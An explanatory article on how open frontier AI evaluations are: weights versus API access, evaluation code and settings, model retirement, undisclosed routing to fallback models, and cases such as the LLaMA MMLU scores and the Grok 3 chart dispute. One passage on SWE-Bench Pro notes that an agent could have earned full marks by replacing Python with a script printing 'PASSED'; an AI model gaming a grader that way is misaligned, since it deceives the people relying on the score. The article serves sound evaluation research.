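# Openness of Evaluation Code, Test Data and Model Weights in Frontier AI Evaluation

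## What produces an evaluation score, and which parts can be withheld

An AI evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of questions or tasks, grading its responses and reporting the result, usually as a percentage. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, publish these results when they release a product. Customers use them to choose between services, and governments and safety researchers use some of them to judge whether a model could help a person make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network.

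Outsiders can rarely check these figures in full, and those who complain tend to call the model "closed", by which they mean different things. Some object that the developer keeps the model to itself, so nobody else can run or inspect it. Others would accept that but dislike the terms on who may use the model and for how long. A third group accepts how the company distributes its model but wants to see the test questions, the grading rules and the software that ran the test, because a score means little to them without these. A company can satisfy any one of these groups without satisfying the others. It may also have reasonable grounds for refusing, since it can't recall a model once it is published, and published test questions end up in training data.

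### The parts behind a number

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 62% on 200 chemistry problems. The parts that produce this score are typical of evaluations.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and alter the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its developer publishes the training data or the tests. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a service, if at all. The most important service for testing is the API (application programming interface), which lets an outsider's program send inputs to the model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs.

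People who test a model through a provider's service may also be testing other parts of that service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists parts that can be hidden from them: instructions that the provider adds before the user's question, filters on the output, web search, and the rule for choosing each next word from the probabilities the model computes.

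Everything else that goes into the 62% is the evaluation procedure. The test items are the 200 problems and their reference answers. The evaluation code, or harness, gives the model each problem and any tools it may use, then collects and grades the answer. The grader, the part of the code that marks answers, might check for an exact match with the reference answer or use a second model to judge; some tests use human experts instead. The settings include the number of attempts per problem, the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness there is in the model's word choice. A run produces transcripts, which are the full record of the model's inputs and outputs.

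As a formula, the score is

S = f(M, T, C, s)

where M is the model, T the test items, C the evaluation code and s the settings. For each problem the code C sends the question to M under the settings s and receives an answer, and the grader awards 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. S is the sum of these marks divided by the number of problems. Here the developer counted 124 ones and 76 zeros.

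Changing any one of the four inputs can change the score, even if the other three stay the same. For example, the score can depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, defines two measures for multiple attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If one model has a 62% chance of solving each of 200 problems, and another always solves the same 124 and never the other 76, both are expected to score 62% on a single attempt. With three attempts, the first model scores about 95% on pass@3 and about 24% on pass^3, while the second scores 62% on both. A score of 62% reported without the number of attempts could come from either model, or from a much weaker one that had several tries.

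The boundary between M and C is less clear when the evaluation tests an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness, the software that lets the model act. It notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the agent harness together.

The name of a well-known test doesn't fully specify the test that was run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites OpenAI's report on its o3 model as an example. The report included ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory procedures, but OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well be an improvement, but it also changes what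 a score means. On 200 chemistry problems with four choices each, a model that knew 49% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about 62%, compared with about 49% if the questions were open-ended.

Pass criteria are the rule for turning a result into a decision, and they are separate from the formula. For example, the developer might have decided beforehand that a score of 70% or more would require extra safeguards before release, so a model that scored 62% could be released without them. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how close it was to the threshold, or whether the developer set the threshold before seeing the result.

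### What an outsider would need

What an outsider needs depends on what the outsider wants to do with the number.

- Repeating it takes the same version of the model (a copy, or API access to that exact version), the 200 problems with their reference answers, the evaluation code, the settings, and the money and hardware for a run. The answer may still come out at 60% or 64%, because models vary from run to run.
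- Reinterpreting it takes less machinery and more description: what kind of problems these were and who wrote them, whether the model had a choice of answers, how chemists do on the same test, which problems the model failed, and what score would have changed the developer's decision.
- Contesting it takes the particulars. A critic who thinks the grader threw out "500 mM" because the reference answer read "0.5 M" has to see the reference answers and the transcripts. If ten of the 76 failures turn out to be correct answers of this kind, the score is 67%. If ten of them turn out to be problems with no right answer, and the critic drops them from the count, it is 65%.

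Transcripts matter because a score alone doesn't show what the model did. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Opus 4.5 scored zero, even though it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

The description should also include the sample size. If the 200 problems are a random draw from a larger pool of chemistry questions, the usual 95% interval around 62% runs from about 55% to 69%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for the number of items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They also ask for at least one sample item with a response, and for an account of which results would have "ruled in" or "ruled out" a dangerous capability.

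Published results seldom come with all this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and checked them for a short list of settings needed to attempt a rerun. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and the limit on answer length in 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a result; the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers none. An empty field does not prove concealment, since much of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, and a setting can go unrecorded through neglect. But the list was minimal, leaving out hardware and random seeds, and a missing setting has the same effect on the reader whether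 it was neglected or withheld.

In the same collection, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark also had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Reuel and colleagues. They distinguish reproducing a score from understanding it, because a report can list every setting and still leave a reader unsure what the test measures.

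### Release, access and disclosure

"Open" is also used for three different things a developer can do with any of these parts. Release means handing over a copy. Access means permission to use something that stays on its owner's machines. Disclosure means publishing a description. The developer in the example could release the 200 problems as a download, give access by keeping them on a server and letting other people submit models for grading, or disclose that there are 200 problems, written by professional chemists, with four possible answers each. The same three options apply to the model, the code and the transcripts.

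Anyone who downloads released material can keep it, but an owner who only provides access can end that access at any time. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) describes what happened with Codex, a closed model for writing code that OpenAI had made available in August 2021. Nearly a hundred research papers relied on Codex, and the researchers used it as a service, without a copy of their own. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model, which, on Blankvoort's account, removed the means of reproducing those papers.

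McCaslin and colleagues concede in a footnote to their standard that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate a result, because the test may have used private versions of the model, private supporting software or private questions. A good description of the 200 problems helps a reader interpret the 62% score but does not let the reader run them.

The best-known scale of openness deals mainly with the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (such as a chat page), API access, downloadable, and fully open. It also sorts what a developer might release into three groups: the model itself, components that help others analyse its risks, and components that help others replicate it. Published evaluation results fall under risk analysis. Test items and evaluation code are listed in none of these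 groups, and "replicate" here means rebuilding the model, which takes much more work than rerunning a test.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that people often use "release" and "access" interchangeably, and argues for keeping them apart. Its definition of access covers permission and whatever else a person needs to use a component once it is available, including money, hardware, skill and documentation. The paper's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. By the paper's estimate, running the model locally took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more before servers. For a university group without that budget, a closed model priced at about a few dollars per million words may be easier to test.

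If one asks only whether the developer released the weights and whether it published the procedure, there are four combinations.

| | Published procedure | Withheld procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Open model** | Anyone with the hardware can put the same 200 problems to the same weights. | Anyone can test the model, but not with the test behind the 62%. |
| **Closed model** | Anyone the developer admits to its service can put the same 200 problems to whatever runs there. | Outsiders have the 62% and the developer's description of how it came about. |

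Real cases do not always fit the table neatly. A developer can publish its evaluation code but withhold the problems, often to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model scores higher because it was exposed to the problems or close copies of them before the test. A developer can also publish the problems but forget to include the settings. The top row does not guarantee a good test. Michaelov and colleagues caution that using an open model does not ensure that the test data are relevant or well chosen.

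### What the definitions of openness require

Two documents from 2024 tried to define what "open" should mean for AI. Both separate the model from its evaluation, but they differ on where one ends and the other begins.

The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the list of approved open-source software licences, issued its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To grant these freedoms, a developer has to supply the parameters (the weights), the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition's examples of code include "validation and testing", but it does not mention benchmark questions.

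A checklist from the Open Source Initiative is more explicit, though the Initiative describes it as a learning tool, not an operating manual. It lists model parameters and the code for "training, validation and testing" among the required components. Evaluation code, evaluation data, evaluation results and the code used to run benchmark tests are optional. So the chemistry developer could keep all 200 problems and the grader to itself and still have an Open Source AI model, if it released its weights and training code and described its training data properly.

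The Open Source Initiative's definition covers what a person needs to modify a system, which does not include the developer's test data. The organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that this approach enables full reproducibility without mandating it. When volunteers applied the definition to existing models, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, passed. The models that failed, including Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok, lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

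*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's release into 17 components and grades it in three cumulative classes. It uses "completeness" for how many components a developer supplies and "openness" for whether their licences are permissive, because "open" had come to mean both and no longer clearly meant either. Evaluation code, evaluation data and evaluation results are three separate components because some benchmarks are software, others are only text or images, and code and data need different licences.

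LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) defines three classes of openness by what a developer must release. The entry class, Open Model, requires the weights and the evaluation results, including the raw outputs. The developer must also give the name and version of any standard benchmark it used and include in full any benchmark it wrote itself. The middle class, Open Tooling, adds the evaluation code, any code needed to replicate the benchmark results, and the evaluation data, though the developer may describe a widely circulated benchmark instead of supplying it. The top class, Open Science, adds the training datasets.

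Under this framework, the chemistry developer must publish the 200 problems, if they are its own, to qualify even for the entry class. A company that reports a score but keeps the test private to guard against contamination therefore gets no class. A company that publishes all its problems, evaluation code and transcripts but withholds its weights also gets no class, because the entry class requires the weights, and there is no way to record that its test is open. The framework's 17 components do not include pass criteria.

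*MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025), an openness scale for music models, scores the evaluation procedure separately. The researchers adapted an existing scale for language models and asked 110 people, most of them music-technology academics, for feedback on a draft with 11 categories. The feedback showed that the draft did not cover how developers had tested their models, so the researchers added "evaluation procedure", which covers evaluation data, metrics and results, as one of eight essential categories.

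They then graded 16 music generators as closed, partial or fully open on each essential category. On evaluation procedure, five were fully open, eleven were partial and none was closed. The partial cases usually lacked evaluation data or details of how the developers had carried out the test. Six of the 16 came without source code or weights, but all six earned at least a partial mark for evaluation procedure. This pattern may not carry over to frontier language models, since these are all music systems with a research paper or technical report behind them. A system can also earn a partial mark when its developers describe a test that nobody else could run.

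## Model weights and API access: what can be tested without a copy of the model

If the chemistry developer publishes all 200 problems, the evaluation code and the settings, and withholds only the weights, an outsider with an API account can rerun the test and check whether the model again scores about 62%. How much more the outsider can learn depends on what the API returns and whether it still runs the system the developer tested.

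### Text, probabilities and weights

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate sampling rule selects one. A text-only API returns only the selected tokens.

On a multiple-choice chemistry problem, a model might assign a probability of 40% to the correct answer, A, and 35% to B. At a temperature of zero, the model always outputs the most likely token, so the tester sees "A", marks it correct, and can't distinguish this model from one that assigns A a probability of 99%. The tester can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times at a higher temperature, but this is slow. Even if the samples follow the model's own probabilities exactly, 200 of them leave a 95% interval of about seven percentage points either side of the 40%. A tester needs about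 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives one time in a thousand.

An API that also returns token probabilities can show the 40% and the 35% in one call. Probabilities also let a tester score a text that the model did not write. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

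This requires probabilities for tokens that the tester chooses. If an API returns probabilities only for the tokens the model picked and a few of the likeliest alternatives, the tester cannot complete the sum when it includes a token outside that list. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered probabilities for user-chosen tokens since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which date from the start of the decade.

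The weights give a tester all of this and access to the model's internals. The tester can read the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer, change them and watch the effect, or train the model further. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five kinds: sampling outputs, fine-tuning (further training), inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information such as the training data. Some can be offered without others. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without showing any internals, and downloadable weights often come without the training data.

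Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. Most evaluations at the time measured only behaviour, so sampling from a model was enough for many of them, preferably after the evaluators had fine-tuned it. Research into why a model behaves as it does often needed access to its internals. Some researchers had dropped projects on the most capable models because they couldn't get enough access.

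### Three problems with testing a service

Michaelov and colleagues ask which scientific conclusions researchers can still draw without a copy of the model. They define a "closed model" more narrowly than usual, as a system such as ChatGPT in a browser, which takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An API with more controls eases some of the difficulties they describe, but they think it seldom removes them.

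A tester who requests a model by name may get different versions at different times. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, "GPT-4o" covered three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which performance differed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) dated three months apart in 2023.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) describes attempts to repeat published experiments. One study had reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages with a 79.9% success rate, but had not recorded the model version. Angermeir and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times on gpt-4-0613 and got a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The model may have changed, the environment they had to rebuild to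 run the translated programs may have affected the results, or the original figure could be wrong. Without knowing the original version, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a service produced its score. A model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so a tester who sees only the service's output can't attribute correct sums to the model. A filter can lower the score by removing a correct answer before the tester sees it. The tester could still evaluate the whole service as a product, provided it stayed stable, but couldn't explain why it did better than a rival.

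The information restriction problem arises when a test requires probabilities or internals that the service does not return. One of the paper's examples is a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual continuation but would work, while "water" would not. To test whether the model distinguishes between them, a researcher needs the probability it assigns to each word. The model's top choice may well be a third word, which would not show whether it rates "leaves" as more likely than "water".

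Michaelov and colleagues point out that asking a model which of two sentences is grammatically correct is a different test from comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Earlier work suggests that asking favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it may overstate the ability of commercial systems compared with open ones.

Their conclusions for six research aims are as follows.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
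|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: showing that some system did a thing at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating how a model behaves | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, after dealing with all three problems | Yes |
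| Explaining behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or training code |

Testers don't need the weights to show that a model can do something or to check a solution it produces, because the result holds whatever happens to the system afterwards. A mathematical proof that passes checking is valid whatever produced it. Some safety findings hold in the same way. If a closed model once gives a tester working instructions for breaking into a network, the tester has shown that the system could do it, even if a later update stops it. Failing to get such instructions is much weaker evidence that the system can't give them, because that conclusion has to cover other prompts and future sessions. API access is therefore better for finding a danger than for ruling one out.

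"Only in principle" is a strict verdict on ordinary evaluation, and whether it applies depends on how much a researcher claims. Michaelov and colleagues are concerned with findings that should hold for later runs of the model. A buyer who wants to know how a service did last week on 200 chemistry problems can learn that from the API. For papers that use closed models, Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting the date and approximate version, so that readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour.

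### The withdrawal of Codex and what developers promise now

Testers can lose access to a closed model within days. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. Willison (2023) wrote in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that this was partly because Codex had been in a free test phase for over a year.

Any count of the papers affected is rough. The AI Snake Oil post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* got 96 by searching preprint abstracts for "Codex", which misses papers published elsewhere and can pick up papers that only mention the model. The post's main objection was that a later researcher who repeats a Codex experiment on a newer model and gets a different result can't know whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong.

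OpenAI advised users to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* relayed the claim that this would improve programming results, while AI Snake Oil said the replacement was worse in some settings. Which was right hardly matters for repeating an old experiment, because the replacement is a different model either way. After the criticism, OpenAI offered researchers continued access through an application form but did not say how long it would last.

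Angermeir and colleagues later came across one of the affected studies, which had tested whether adding certain information about a program to the prompt helps a model summarise the code. They could not repeat most of the work, including the experiments on how much each kind of added information contributed, because it had used a Codex model. They could rerun the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the study had not recorded the version. None of the published figures fell within the 95% ranges from their 30 runs, and for Python and PHP the method now did worse than the baseline.

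Missing files were a more common obstacle than retired models in a review by Angermeir and colleagues. They looked at 85 studies from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Fifty had no code or data, or too little to recover. They selected 18 that used OpenAI models and seemed complete. Missing files caused problems in six of these and retired models in five. Only five of the 18 ran, and none reproduced fully.

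An outsider can rebuild missing evaluation code but cannot restore a retired model. One of the five studies came without its evaluation code and used a model that OpenAI has since retired. Angermeir and colleagues rebuilt all of the code except one metric from the documentation, but they could not restore the model.

Retirement has since become routine. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In about 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Peer review alone can last for much of the time a commercial model is available. A third of the papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025, came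 out after its retirement.

The count leaves out papers that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose results are even harder to repeat. It also reasonably assumes that open-weight models are never retired. Wolfrath and colleagues used a closed model, GPT-4o, to extract the model names from the abstracts, and they reported its dated version.

Developers now make two promises about old models, and neither guarantees that outsiders can keep using them. The first is stability. OpenAI lets users "pin" a dated version and says it will not make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well this holds in practice. The promise also ends when OpenAI retires the version. In 2023, according to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI kept such versions available for three months. Periods have since lengthened, and on the schedule that Wolfrath and colleagues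 recorded, the base version of GPT-5 was due to remain available from August 2025 to 11 December 2026.

Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but outsiders can't use the model in the meantime. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies, and says it hopes to make past models public again at some point. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that all paying users could still use it.

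To solve the versioning problem, Michaelov and colleagues would want a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions and some assurance that both are trustworthy. They knew of no provider that offered all three.

### When one endpoint is several components

An endpoint is the address to which a tester's program sends requests, and different models may answer requests sent to the same address. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a well-documented case because the company disclosed the arrangement and several testers measured its effect.

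Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. In Fable 5, classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's own applications and the API handled flagged prompts differently. In the applications, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs for it. The API returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on a "fallback" that sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8.

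Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs independent benchmarks, tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and ranked it first on its index, with a score of 64.9. The entry named Opus 4.8 as the fallback model and reported that it was used on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8, and fell back on 9% of the questions. The fallback is unlikely to account for this lead, because Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions in both cases. It does help Fable 5 against other companies' models, compared with counting every refusal as a failure.

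How much the fallback helps depends on the subject. The Batch reports that Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 first with the fallback and then with refusals counted as failures. Its score on the company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, its score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it fell from second place to 94th.

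Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long practical tasks, reports separate pass rates for the tasks Fable 5 completed on its own (22.8%) and those where Opus 4.8 stepped in (17.6%). The overall rate was 22.0%. The 22.8% comes closest to a score for Fable 5 alone, but it covers only the tasks that the classifiers let through, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

A good reason to publish the blended score is that people who pay for Fable 5 get the classifiers and the fallback along with the model, so a test of the service should include them. The Batch notes that a score without the classifiers would describe a version the public can't use. It adds that a score with them may become outdated, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Testers can address much of the difficulty by stating how often the fallback occurred and on which tasks. When Artificial Analysis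 tested the successor, Fable 5.1, in September, it again used the fallback and reported that other models had produced about 4% of the output.

An outsider would struggle to notice such undisclosed routing from scores alone. If the chemistry developer sent one request in ten to a cheaper model that scores 52%, the expected score would fall from 62% to 61%, well within the seven-point margin of error of a 200-question test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also argues that benchmark performance cannot expose covert substitution or partial routing, and proposes a statistical test of the outputs instead.

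*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another method, for auditing resellers that offer many companies' models through a single endpoint. The auditor asks the endpoint for random output and matches its biases, which are characteristic of the model, against a collection of known fingerprints. The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, but only if the substitute's fingerprint is already in the collection, which would exclude a developer's unreleased model.

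Using an API also means sending the test questions to whoever runs it. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, therefore declined to test the model on its private questions. A tester with a copy of the weights can keep the questions on its own machines.

### The argument over insisting on weights

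Some researchers concluded early on that science should not depend on closed models at all. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, a 2023 essay excerpted by Willison, the computational linguist Anna Rogers argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for scientific purposes. She proposed that no model should be a required baseline, meaning an existing system against which researchers must compare a new one, unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. Researchers could still use GPT-4 under this rule, but a reviewer couldn't reject a paper for leaving it out. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major conferences in the field, now gives its reviewers similar guidance.

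The rule also applies to grading. Blankvoort observes that many researchers use closed models as judges of other models' answers, sometimes several at once. When a developer retires one of these judges, later researchers can't repeat the grading, even if the tested model was open.

One drawback of insisting on weights, though, is that it can make research less relevant. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial services, and a study of how those services affect them has to test the services they use. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this purpose, and also as an upper reference point for what any system can do.

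A rule that admitted only open-weight models would also exclude much of the frontier. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in July 2026 that open models had never taken a clear lead over closed ones. Many questions about dangerous capabilities concern the most capable systems, and on those questions a safety researcher learns more from an imperfect test through an API than from a perfect test of a weaker model.

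Running the largest open-weight models is also expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At about $25,000 per processor, the hardware would cost $875,000 just to hold the weights. Shared facilities partly address this problem. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open models.

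Most people who can't afford the hardware to run an open-weight model rent access to one from a hosting company, and so face some of the same problems as users of closed services. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that such a tester is using one provider's endpoint, which changes over time and differs from other providers' endpoints in model variant, maximum input length and reliability. Hosts may also quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, which can alter its answers.

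Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose four open-weight models so that others could replicate the study, but queried all four through hosted APIs. One ran at reduced precision, a second switched hosts after some early queries, and a third had an address ending in "latest", which the provider can redirect to a new model. Hung recorded these details, so later researchers at least know what to look for.

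Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, gives reason to doubt Michaelov and colleagues' claim that hosted open-weight models resolve the versioning problem. Sarkar used a single commercial host to measure how consistently eight open models did the same task when asked repeatedly. Within ten weeks the host had withdrawn four of the eight. Another model had returned no successful answers in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own time limit was the cause, but could not check because the host had by then retired that model too. Researchers who had saved the weights, along with a record of the software and precision, could still run these models elsewhere, an option that researchers who had used Codex never had.

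## Evaluation code: the prompts, tools, settings and graders behind a number

Saving a model's weights keeps only one of the four inputs to a score constant. Two testers with identical weights and the same 200 chemistry problems can report different scores, because each must decide how to ask the questions, how long the model may work on them and what counts as a correct answer. Most of these decisions are in the evaluation code and its settings.

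### How one model gets several scores

A tester can send the model a bare question, include a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason first and end with a set phrase. The code then looks for the answer in the model's output, often by searching for words such as "The answer is". Some mathematics training data teach models to put the final answer in a box instead. If the chemistry model did this on ten of the 124 problems it solved, and the code did not look for boxes, its score would fall from 62% to 57%. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Lambert cites a survey of prompting techniques for the claim that a formatting mismatch can reduce a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

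The number of attempts also has to go into the code. To measure pass@k, testers can take more than k samples, n in all, and count the correct ones, c. For each problem they then compute

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. A problem that the model solves in three of ten samples counts as 0.30 towards pass@1 and 0.92 towards pass@5.

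Voting uses many samples too, but the code grades only the answer that the model gave most often. This helps when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, a vote over 64 samples picks the right one about 99% of the time. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, the vote is right only about a third of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

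A limit on tokens or time can stop the model before it has finished. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, when the time limits were made three to five times longer.

Extra tools can raise or lower a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give examples of both in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. A code-search tool added about two points on one coding benchmark, while another company cut its agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Lambert's most extreme case is one environment in the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. A harness crafted for one environment may well supply part of the solution, so this result doesn't show the usual effect of a harness.

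Graders sometimes score agents too low and sometimes too high. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a widely used coding benchmark that grades an agent's changes to a program by running hidden tests. The old grader could not install the hidden tests if the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, lost 44 runs to this fault. The old grader would also have given full marks to an agent that left the program unchanged and replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

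These problems remain when a model's weights are open, and the tester's choice of software to run the model adds another. Lambert cites three bugs in vLLM, a popular program for running models, that held the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. Fixing the bugs raised the rate to 99.9% with the same weights.

### Three scores for LLaMA on one test

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three public implementations of the test on the same models: the original code from the test's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

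| Implementation | What earns the point | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The correct letter is the most probable of A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The model generates the correct letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI harness (January 2023) | The full text of the correct answer is the most probable of the four | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Suppose the model's most likely next word is "Zygote" and its second most likely is the correct answer letter. The original code ignores "Zygote" and awards the point, but HELM marks the answer wrong. The EleutherAI harness compares the summed log-probabilities of the full answers, which disadvantages long answers unless the code corrects for length.

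LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM but trailed it by 3.9 under the EleutherAI harness, so the choice of code decided which model looked better. The prompts also differed slightly. The EleutherAI version left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the scoring rule alone. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues later found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that models' relative performance on such tests is highly sensitive to small details like these.

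Hugging Face could trace the difference because all three teams had published their code. Volunteers then changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Hugging Face also needed the models themselves to make the comparison, because the EleutherAI method uses the probability of text that the tester chooses, which closed services do not usually provide.

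### The dispute over Grok 3's charts

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition held a week earlier. The post labelled the result "cons@64", meaning it came from a vote over 64 answers. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this result with a single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high).

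| Model | Single answer | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not given |

When each model gave only one answer, OpenAI's model came first. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that his company had followed OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix thought this was not quite accurate. OpenAI had also shown scores based on voting among several answers, but it used voting for its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini did better even without it.

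The label and the single-answer scores let any reader check, without access to the model, whether xAI had compared like with like. They did not show which model was better for the same amount of computing. A "single answer" from a reasoning model can take anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes of work, and xAI did not report how much computing either kind of score required. The o3-mini figure also came from another tester, MathArena, whose settings may have differed. The year's two AIME papers have only 30 problems in total, so Grok 3 mini's deficit of 4.6 points amounts to fewer than two problems.

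Outsiders could not easily check Grok 3's scores either. Subscribers could use its reasoning mode in xAI's applications, but API access was still weeks away, and xAI was still training the model. Published settings are of limited help if the model or test changes between runs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* suggests this may have happened with o3's score on FrontierMath.

### How far the harness moves agent scores

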